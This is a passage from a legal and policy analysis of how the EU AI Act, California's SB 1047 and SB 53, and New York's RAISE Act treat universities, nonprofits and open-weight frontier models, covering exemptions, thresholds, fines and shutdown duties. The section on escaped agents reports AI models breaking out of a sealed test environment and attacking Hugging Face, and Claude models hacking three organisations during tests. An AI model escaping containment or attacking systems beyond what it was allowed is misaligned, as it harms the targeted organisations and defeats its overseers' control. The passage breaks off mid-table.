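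The preamble to the final Act gives two reasons for the open-source exemption, both in Recital 102, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. The first is that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that they are presumed to offer "high levels of transparency and openness" if the developer publishes the weights and the information on architecture and use. Recital 103 excludes monetised components from the exemption. Recital 104 states that for a model with systemic risk, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer from complying.

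### Does the reasoning hold up?

The rationale for withholding the exemption is persuasive for the four duties in Article 55. A business deciding whether to build on a model needs to know what the model can do and how to run it, and a good open release provides most of that. But the release alone doesn't show whether the developer tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons. Outsiders can run such tests afterwards, but they aren't obliged to, and by then anyone may have a copy. How much open weights increase the danger, or help defend against it, is a separate empirical question.

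The Act excuses open-source developers from disclosing information that their releases don't necessarily reveal, so openness is a weaker substitute for documentation than Recital 102 suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that regulators can request includes the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A developer can meet the open-source conditions without publishing any of these beyond the required training summary. Apertus and Olmo disclose far more than the Act demands, but a company can get the same exemption by posting weights with a short guide.

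The transparency argument also doesn't explain why the documentation duties return above 10^25 training operations. If businesses can learn enough from the published weights and instructions of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, they should be able to learn about as much from those of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25. A more convincing reason is that regulators cannot supervise safety work without records of the training and testing. That justifies restoring the technical documentation duty, but it is a weaker argument for restoring the separate duty to inform businesses, much of which an open developer already meets by publishing.

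Lawmakers could have kept that part of the exemption for systemic-risk models and still applied all of Article 55, but this would have saved developers little money. Testing and risk reduction will probably cost a noncommercial developer far more than writing a document for businesses, and an exemption from those duties would contradict the Act's reasoning.

The innovation argument in Recital 102 also applies to models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A large open model may be worth more to researchers than a small one, because few of them could train it themselves. Withholding the exemption trades some of this benefit for safety. Someone who thinks the duties on systemic-risk models do little for safety, or would stop universities from releasing such models at all, will see this as a bad trade.

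### Does the Code of Practice make compliance easier?

A provider can show compliance through the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has no general exemption for open systemic-risk models, but it makes one sensible allowance for them by applying its security measures only until the developer publicly releases the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model the public can already download. Companies make the most capable open-weight models, so this exemption could benefit a university even if it kept its own model private.

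The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. They may be exempt from some reporting commitments, and they can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for help with model evaluations. They still have to assess and reduce systemic risk. Under the EU's usual definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The definition covers any organisation engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a small nonprofit may qualify. A large university will not, however few of its staff work on the model.

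Small teams would still find some of the Code demanding. The European Commission's report on risk responsibility lists four roles that providers must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need adequate staff, money, information and computing. The report takes account of proportionality, a general principle of EU law, so a team of ten could presumably combine some roles. But assurance loses much of its value if people check their own work.

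Signing the Code is optional. A provider who doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its model. ppc.land reported in July 2025 that Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, would not sign. A company with a large legal department can handle these extra demands more easily than a university lab.

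Formal technical standards could eventually offer more legal certainty than the Code, because a provider who follows them is presumed to comply, which the Code can't guarantee. The European Parliament's research service found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

### What changed in 2026?

The EU left this exemption unchanged when it amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 8, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists 11 changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and two new prohibitions, but none to Articles 51 to 55. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, although Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with technical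 progress.

The bigger change for developers came on August 2, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines. A recall has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open developer before release, and the AI Office encourages providers to talk to it informally during training.

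Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, which is harsh on a small developer. Article 99 limits fines on small companies to the lower of a percentage and a fixed sum, and the 2026 amendments extended this limit to small mid-caps, but it doesn't apply to fines under Article 101. The Commission can consider the circumstances, including whether the provider followed the Code, so a fine near the maximum seems unlikely for a cooperative nonprofit.

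The Commission has limited staff for this work. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that enforcement had been criticized for its pace and resources. The Commission has concentrated on large companies so far. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their practices.

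Universities can't count on going unnoticed, however. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites businesses that build on a model to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Thousands of businesses could build on a popular open model, including some that compete with its developer. The Act also gives providers until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, but Apertus came out a month too late to qualify.

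### What would developers A and B owe?

Developer A, the university with $5 billion in yearly revenue, and Developer B, the nonprofit with $30 million, each trained an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If they place their models on the EU market and the research exemption doesn't apply, both are in the top tier, and their free licences don't exempt them from any obligations.

Each would have to notify the Commission once it knew its training run would pass 10^25 operations, which in practice means at the planning stage. Each would also have to meet all four duties in Article 53 and all four in Article 55, and appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. They could contest the classification, but with training compute at 20 times the threshold, they would need very weak test results to succeed.

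Their size would affect how they comply and how much they could be fined. B could probably use the Code's simpler reporting for small enterprises, while A could not. A's maximum fine would be 3% of its revenue, or $150 million. For B, 3% would be $900,000, so the maximum would instead be €15 million, more than half of what it takes in each year.

If A and B are outside the EU, they could also clearly exclude the EU market. The European Commission accepts that a developer that does this is not the provider if another business brings the model into the EU as part of a product. That business would then take on the provider's duties. A licence with this exclusion would no longer be open source in the Act's sense, but A and B would have no exemption at this scale anyway.

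If the developers had stopped training at 9 × 10^24 operations, and the Commission had not designated their models as posing systemic risk, each would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and would have a general duty to cooperate with regulators.

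## Does the EU's research exemption cover a university that trains a frontier model?

The exemption covers the university while it trains and studies the model internally, but probably not after it posts the weights for anyone to download. The AI Act has two research clauses, and neither gives much protection after a public release. Universities usually publish their models, whereas a company can keep one in-house for months, so the clauses may protect companies more than universities.

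### The two research clauses

Article 2(6) exempts a model and its output from the entire Act if the model was developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The clause has no time limit, so a laboratory could run a model for years and remain exempt, as long as it used the model only for that purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act research, testing and development that happen before the developer puts the model into service or places it on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. The work can have a commercial aim, because Recital 25, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity". The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

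A university that is still training a model can therefore rely on Article 2(8), whatever it plans to do with the model. If it plans a release, though, the clause works more like a postponement of its duties. The European Commission expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks from the start of the main training run, and a university that didn't do so couldn't go back and do it afterwards. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) also separates the debate about models that never leave the developer from the duties that providers of covered models may have before release.

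It is less clear whether Article 2(6) still applies after a model is published. The clause mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) read this literally. They think the clause covers use inside a research institution or by a direct research collaborator, and that publishing a model may fall outside it.

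A university could reply that publishing is part of science. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release their code and models, and other researchers need them to check the results. Wernick and Meding acknowledge this argument but note that uploading a model isn't strictly necessary for carrying out the research. A university would be safer planning around their cautious reading, because the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market make no exception for research.

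### Why a free release can count as placing on the market

The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples of making a model available include uploading it to a public repository for direct download, which is how most universities release their models.

A university's best argument is that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, for the general meaning of that term. Under the guide, a nonprofit can be engaged in commercial activity if it supplies products in a business-related context, which depends partly on how regularly it supplies them and what it intends. Occasional supply by a charity normally doesn't count. A university therefore has a reasonable case if it posts one model alongside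 a paper, but a much weaker one if it releases a new version every few months and promotes it to businesses.

The Commission left small academic models out of the Act by raising a compute threshold, not by exempting noncommercial developers, so its decision is little help to a university with a very large model.

A university that releases its model under a research-only licence can more easily argue that the model exists solely for science, but if that argument fails, it cannot fall back on the open-source exemption. A free licence keeps that exemption but lets any company use the model commercially, which makes "sole purpose" hard to argue. The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a university with one would lose nothing under the Act by restricting it to researchers, although the public would lose an open model.

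### How a university could lose the exemption

Under Wernick and Meding's reading, a university that gives the weights to another university for joint research probably keeps the exemption. Sharing them with a company is riskier because Recital 25 treats scientific and product-oriented research separately, so a model that serves both no longer has science as its sole purpose. Wernick and Meding add that researchers often can't foresee when a partnership will cross that line. Article 2(8) can still cover joint product research, but the Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer makes it available to another business in the EU that will build on it.

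A university loses the exemption if it lets the public use its model through a hosted demo, even if the weights stay on its own servers. The Commission counts offering a chatbot on a website as placing the underlying model on the market. A demo open only to study participants would be easier to defend as research.

A university could lose the exemption even if it gives outsiders no access to the model. The Commission's examples include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Screening applicants or grading exams with the model would plausibly count as such a use, but testing it on old exam papers would not.

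A university can plan a spin-out company without losing the protection of Article 2(8), because that clause covers product development. It probably loses the protection once it hands the model's weights to the company. The university would then usually be the model's provider, because it developed the model and supplied it first, and the company would be responsible for the product it built. But if the company commissioned the model from the university and released it under its own name, the company is the provider.

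**Commercial use by others.** If the university has already released the model freely, a business that builds on it doesn't much change the university's position, because the upload itself probably placed the model on the market. If a business ignores a research-only licence, it would be harsh to treat that as evidence of the university's purpose, but the university should still be able to show that it tried to enforce the licence.

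### Who is the provider when a consortium trains the model?

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself.

The guidelines also say that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. By similar reasoning, a supercomputing centre that only supplied chips, or a foundation that only paid for them, should not become the provider. A funder would become the provider if it commissioned the model and released it under its own name.

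The coordinator would then have to answer for work that other institutions did. It would need their training records and test results to meet its own duties, but it might have no authority to demand them. One partner might also upload its copy of the weights before the others are ready, which could end the Article 2(8) protection for the whole project. A consortium should therefore agree before training who may release the model, who keeps the records and who pays for compliance.

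### The dispute over escaped agents

The most prominent test of the research clauses has involved two companies, not universities. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission before going public.

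*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers argued Article 2(8) puts such testing outside the Act. The argument is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's two models, because the company had already released it. The Commission treats further development of a model as part of that model's life, so a provider can't make a released model exempt again by testing it in-house.

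The unreleased model is a harder case. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Its guidelines offer only limited support for this, since they mention internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, and a security test of a future product doesn't obviously meet either condition. Pistillo's reading is also less favourable to the Commission's view. He argues that the Act covers a model its developer uses internally, unless the use is solely scientific, but that testing before internal use begins is arguably exempt.

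Article 2(8) doesn't protect real-world testing, but it's unclear whether the agents' attacks on real systems count as that. Wernick and Meding describe a real-world test as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An escape doesn't fit that description well, and the companies hadn't set out to run such a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but it doesn't settle what Article 2(8) means.

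Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the Commission's case-by-case approach "not enough for legal certainty". He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models.

The Commission has moved slowly towards enforcement. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

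As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Stanciuc adds that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then rely on the duties that apply throughout a model's life, though this argument would be strongest for models that the companies had released or went on to release.

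### Why the research clauses help companies

Companies may be able to use both clauses. According to Wernick and Meding, Article 2(8) seems to protect commercial developers' internal research, and some commentators would let a corporate unit such as Google Health use Article 2(6) in certain circumstances. New York's clause for academic research, by contrast, names colleges and universities.

Companies can also benefit from the exemption for longer by delaying a model's release. Pistillo points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A company might never release its strongest model and still use it to develop the next one. California's law expressly requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, while the AI Act doesn't explicitly cover models used only in-house.

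Narrowing the exemptions to bring companies under the rules could hurt universities. If the Commission treated all internal use as placing a model on the market, a university only studying its own model would lose the Article 2(8) exemption. It would then have to prove under Article 2(6) that science was its sole purpose, which is difficult for a project with industrial partners. A clearer boundary would help researchers and developers. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

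Some duties should arguably still apply during research, whoever does it. Lagodinsky argues that the danger arises once the technology exists, even before the public gets access to it. An agent could escape from a university's test environment too, and a university may have fewer security staff to notice.

### Developers A and B before and after release

Developer A, the university, and Developer B, the nonprofit, each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Article 2(8) covers them both while they train and test in-house, as it would cover a company. It is doubtful that either can rely on Article 2(6), because they intend to release the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. If they plan to release in the EU, they should still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold, and start assessing risks when the main training run begins.

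Posting the weights probably places their models on the EU market and makes them providers with the full systemic-risk duties. Each could argue that the release wasn't a commercial activity. B, the nonprofit, might have the weaker argument despite being far smaller, because it exists to build and publish models and so supplies them more regularly than a university that does so once.

If A and B instead kept the weights in-house and used the models only for science, Article 2(6) would exempt them indefinitely, however much compute they had used.

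## How did California's bills treat universities, nonprofits and open models?

Neither of California's two bills exempted universities, nonprofits or open-source projects as such. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, tried to spare them with cost thresholds and narrower duties. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, exempts developers below a revenue threshold from most of its duties. A university above that threshold therefore owes the same duties as a large AI company, while a nonprofit below it with an identical model owes only a few light ones that carry no fine.

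State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, but SB 1047 was much stricter. Its final version would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing, so an exemption from it is worth less than one from SB 1047 would have been.

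### An exemption for harmless models

Early versions of SB 1047 exempted a developer if its model wasn't dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, describes a "positive safety determination", which required a developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. In April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

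A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing its planned model with an existing one. The new model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable overall. The existing model had to either have the exemption already or fall outside the bill and plainly lack hazardous capabilities. A developer that couldn't make this comparison could train the model under the bill's safeguards, test it and then claim the exemption. Either way, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption before training by honest mistake could avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and not running the model until the developer complied with the bill.

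The limited duty exemption depended on how dangerous the model was, regardless of the developer's status, purpose, licence or wealth. It might have suited universities, which usually trail the leading companies, because a university training a weaker model could have cited a company's certification of a stronger one. Open release wouldn't have changed the test much, because every developer had to consider what capabilities outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning the model.

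The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the exemption was a catch-22 because developers couldn't test a model before training it, but couldn't train it until they had made the safety determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that this misread the bill. A developer only had to consider whether it could make the determination, and could still train the model with safeguards if it couldn't. The committee expected most developers to train with safeguards.

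The exemption was still removed. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quoted the Chamber's objection with approval and proposed removing the exemption. Its other, better reason was that the bill assumed any model above the compute threshold was risky, so excusing some of those models completely made little sense. But without the exemption, a university with a model over the threshold could no longer argue that the model was harmless, whereas a provider can do so under the EU's AI Act.

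### How the thresholds changed

Legislators rewrote the scope of the bill several times in 2024. The table shows the changes that mattered most to universities and open-source developers.

| Version | Models covered | When fine-tuning created a new covered model | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Above 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | Never: a modified copy remained a derivative | Every copy in the possession of "a person" |
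| June 5 | Above 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Above 25% of the original training compute | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard licences |
| June 18 committee amendments | Same | From 3 × 10^25 operations | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controlled |
| Final text, August | Same | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost also exceeded $10 million | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled |

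The California Legislature's June 5 text removed the performance test, which may have helped universities more than any other change. The largest K2-Horizon model took only about 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train, but under the April wording it could have been a covered model if it performed as well as a model that could be trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The $100 million test replaced it. Developers had to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a university with donated chips would have had to count their full value. At the low rental rate used earlier for Apertus, 10^26 operations cost about $180 million, so at first the cost test would have excluded nobody training at that scale. If computing costs halve every two and a half years, a run of that size would cost less than $100 million after about two years. A state agency could have changed the compute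 thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

### Who was responsible for a modified model?

Responsibility passed from the original developer to whoever modified the model once fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. This threshold left universities ample room to work on other people's models, since reaching it would have taken almost five times the compute used to train Apertus from scratch.

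The August amendments added the $10 million minimum. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents it as permanent protection for the open-source ecosystem, because no agency could lower it. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to stress its concessions, but the bill's text supports him on this point. At the same rental rate, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $54 million, so the dollar minimum would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the compute threshold.

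Another August amendment made each developer count only its own fine-tuning, because someone who downloads an open model often can't tell how much others have already done.

The same threshold put a heavier burden on a university that published a model, because the university remained responsible for taking reasonable care over copies that other people fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.

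The August amendments eased this burden without removing it. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. They would also have been responsible only for harms their own conduct caused or materially enabled.

The final definition of a derivative was also badly drafted. Read literally, the text the California Legislature passed counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would have left out, probably by accident, the cheap modifications that worried the committee.

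### The shutdown duty and open weights

Open-source developers objected most to the shutdown duty. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative on all computers in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. A university can switch off its own servers but can't stop copies that other people have downloaded. Taken literally, the duty would have made open release of a covered model impossible unless the model qualified for the limited duty exemption.

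The Assembly committee acknowledged that this had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community", but the objection it quoted came from the Chamber of Commerce, which argued that developers might be liable for uses they couldn't control and would stop publishing their models. Academics made similar complaints. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown duty would badly damage open-source development, and that the bill would hurt academic research, which relies on open-source work.

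By then the committee's amendments had already excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, including unmodified copies. The final text limited the shutdown duty to training and to models the developer controlled. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that developers would not have had to shut down released weights on other people's computers.

The amendments answered the objection about a "kill switch", but an open developer would still have faced a harder decision at release. Before publishing a model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, including after someone removed its safeguards. The bill would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable, and a developer that misjudged the risk would have had no way to recall the weights.

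### Other concessions to academics

The final bill gave academics and open-source developers seats on the Board of Frontier Models rather than an exemption. The nine-member board, which would have approved new thresholds and audit rules, was to include two academics and one person from the open-source community.

An early clause required cloud providers to publish uniform prices but let them offer free or discounted computing to academic institutions and for noncommercial research. Legislators dropped the pricing requirement in August, so the exception was no longer needed.

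The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. The rule applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. Most university and public supercomputers would have been too small to qualify. JUPITER, the largest public machine discussed earlier, has about 24,000 chips. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

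### What did Newsom object to?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Its coverage of universities and open models was not a stated reason for the veto, and the message mentions neither open source nor any burden on academic developers.

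He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

If Newsom is right that small models can be just as dangerous, a modest budget is a poor reason to exempt a developer. If he is also right that the danger depends on use, a university that only studies its model in a laboratory has a better case for exemption than one that releases it to the public. Newsom didn't draw either conclusion, and he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

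After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts. The law he then signed, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it did little to meet his objection about small models. In the findings at the start of the law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and suggests that the state may need more legislation then. For now, it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also praises California's public and private universities but doesn't propose to treat them differently.

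### Two tiers under SB 53

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test with a $500 million test of the developer's revenue. SB 1047 did not cover models that fell below its cost threshold. Under SB 53, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, and its revenue determines how many.

Developers below the revenue line keep the light duties described earlier. Several details make these easier for academic and open projects:

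- The release report can be part of a model card, the descriptive document that most open developers already publish.
- Giving a model to another institution mainly to develop or evaluate it isn't deployment, so it doesn't trigger the report.
- Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who did such work. The SB 53 rules don't cover a volunteer who spots a danger in a community project.

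A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, by default every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. An earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

**Only large frontier developers face fines under the act.** They can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller developer that skips its release report breaks the law but faces no fine. Under the whistleblower rules, however, an employee can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, and a court can order the developer to stop retaliating and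 to pay the employee's legal fees.

This makes the lower tier nearly voluntary for a nonprofit. A careful nonprofit will still comply, because there is little paperwork and a public violation would damage its reputation. But the state has little power to make a careless one comply, even if its model is as capable as a large company's.

### Does the law cover public universities?

It is unclear whether SB 53 covers public universities. The act defines a frontier developer as "a person" who trains a frontier model, but it doesn't define "person". SB 1047 defined the term with a list of companies, associations and other bodies, ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". That would have covered Stanford, a private university, but probably not the University of California, which is part of the state.

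Without a definition, a court would have to work out what the legislature meant. California courts often presume that general words in a statute exclude government bodies if including them would interfere with their public functions. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" under California's False Claims Act, partly because that law's heavy damages could threaten their ability to provide education. SB 53's penalties are much smaller, and a duty to report a dangerous incident would hardly interfere with a university's teaching, so a court could decide either way.

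If the law doesn't cover public universities, it exempts them because of their status, and California's legislature never openly debated this as an exemption. Stanford would have to publish a safety framework for a model that Berkeley could release without any paperwork, even though public ownership has no obvious bearing on how dangerous the model is.

### Does someone who modifies an open model count its original training?

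The computing used to train a model originally probably doesn't count toward whether someone who later modifies it is a frontier developer. It counts toward the model's total, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold.

Suppose a university downloads a model that a company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The new version is still a frontier model, but the university has used only a hundredth of the threshold, so it has no duties as a frontier developer.

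The lenient reading fits the text better, though a stricter one is possible. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those count the original training run. But the stricter reading would make almost anyone who fine-tuned a large open model a frontier developer, and would give little meaning to the words "the person has used, or intends to use".

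It also leaves a gap. If the company had used 8 × 10^25 operations and the university had added 3 × 10^25, together they would have produced a frontier model, but neither would have used 10^26 operations itself. No one would then have any duties under the law for that model. The EU avoids this by counting the computing behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. California's approach is less burdensome for academics who build on open models, but two commercial developers could use the same gap.

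### Developers A and B in California

If a private university with $5 billion in yearly revenue and a nonprofit with $30 million each trained an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 would treat them differently because of their revenue. SB 1047 would have treated them alike, because its coverage depended on the market value of the training run.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
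| Safety protocol and yearly audit under SB 1047 | Owed | Owed |
| Maximum fine for a first harmful violation under SB 1047 | About $36 million | About $36 million |
| Tier under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Published safety framework under SB 53 | Owed | Not required |
| Release report and incident reporting under SB 53 | Owed, with risk summaries | Owed, in short form |
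| Maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |

SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At the rental rate used above, the compute for each run was worth about $360 million. B could therefore have faced a fine larger than its yearly income for a model trained on donated chips. The fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

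SB 53's revenue test avoids that result, but the California Legislature left "gross revenues" undefined. The law specifies only that they are annual, come from the previous calendar year and include those of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A university would therefore have to include the revenue of a hospital company it controls, even if the hospital has nothing to do with AI.

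The law doesn't specify whether tuition, research grants, gifts and investment returns, which make up much of a private university's income, count as revenue. Nothing in it limits the test to commercial revenue or revenue from AI. With $5 billion, A would exceed $500 million on almost any reading. A smaller university might exceed it only if grants counted. Universities' fiscal years also tend to end in the summer, so some would have to recalculate their revenue for the calendar year.

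Donated computing could push a nonprofit over the revenue threshold, because US nonprofits often record gifts in kind as revenue at their market value. If B had to count its $360 million of donated computing, its revenue would rise from $30 million to $390 million, still below the $500 million threshold. A donated run of about 2.6 × 10^26 operations would bring its revenue to $500 million. B could then become a large frontier developer the following year without any more cash to pay for compliance. The legislature may not have intended this, but the text doesn't rule it out.

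Who controls B also matters. If a company set up a nonprofit to publish its models and kept control of it, the company would count as an affiliate, so this structure wouldn't avoid the revenue threshold. Donating money or chips alone doesn't make a company an affiliate.

### CalCompute and the yearly review

Both bills also offered academics help with computing. SB 1047 originally assigned the state's Department of Technology to create the CalCompute cluster. The August amendments aimed to place it within the University of California, which Calvin says was meant to support academic and open-source researchers who lack large-scale computing. SB 53 keeps the preference for placing the cluster there.

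CalCompute is still a plan, and under the law even the planning depends on funding from the legislature. By January 1, 2027, a 14-member consortium, with four members from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, must propose a design, a budget and rules for choosing projects. If the state eventually builds a large enough machine, it could help a university reach SB 53's threshold. Whether the law covered the university would then depend on whether the university is a "person".

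The yearly review of definitions could settle such questions. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the Department of Technology must aim for the term "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" ones. That aim could support counting only the money a developer can spend on AI, and leaving out a university's hospital income or a nonprofit's donated chips. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Total revenue meets those criteria better than an estimate of an AI project's budget.

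SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute thresholds by regulation. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and any change needs a new law.

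## Why does New York exempt universities when Illinois does not?

New York's exemption is most likely left over from an earlier, much stricter bill. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have applied all its duties to any developer that spent over $100 million on training, regardless of revenue, so a university with a very large computing grant could have faced them all. In 2026 New York replaced those duties with lighter ones modelled on California's, but it kept the exemption and extended it to Empire AI, the state's own academic computing project. Illinois started from the lighter template and did not exempt universities. New York's exemption has limited effect, because a New York university that published a frontier model would probably still have duties under the Illinois and California laws.

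### How New York's clause changed

New York's bill A. 6453, as introduced in 2025, put the exemption in its definition of a "large developer", the group that had nearly all the duties. Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. The bill repeated this exclusion in a rule for developers about to train their first model large enough to put them in that group, so a university doing academic research didn't have to write a safety protocol before training either.

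The New York State Senate's rewritten act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moved the exemption to its own section and changed most of its terms.

| | Bill as introduced, 2025 | Act as rewritten, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt institutions | Accredited colleges and universities anywhere | Accredited colleges and universities in New York State, plus the Empire AI consortium and institute |
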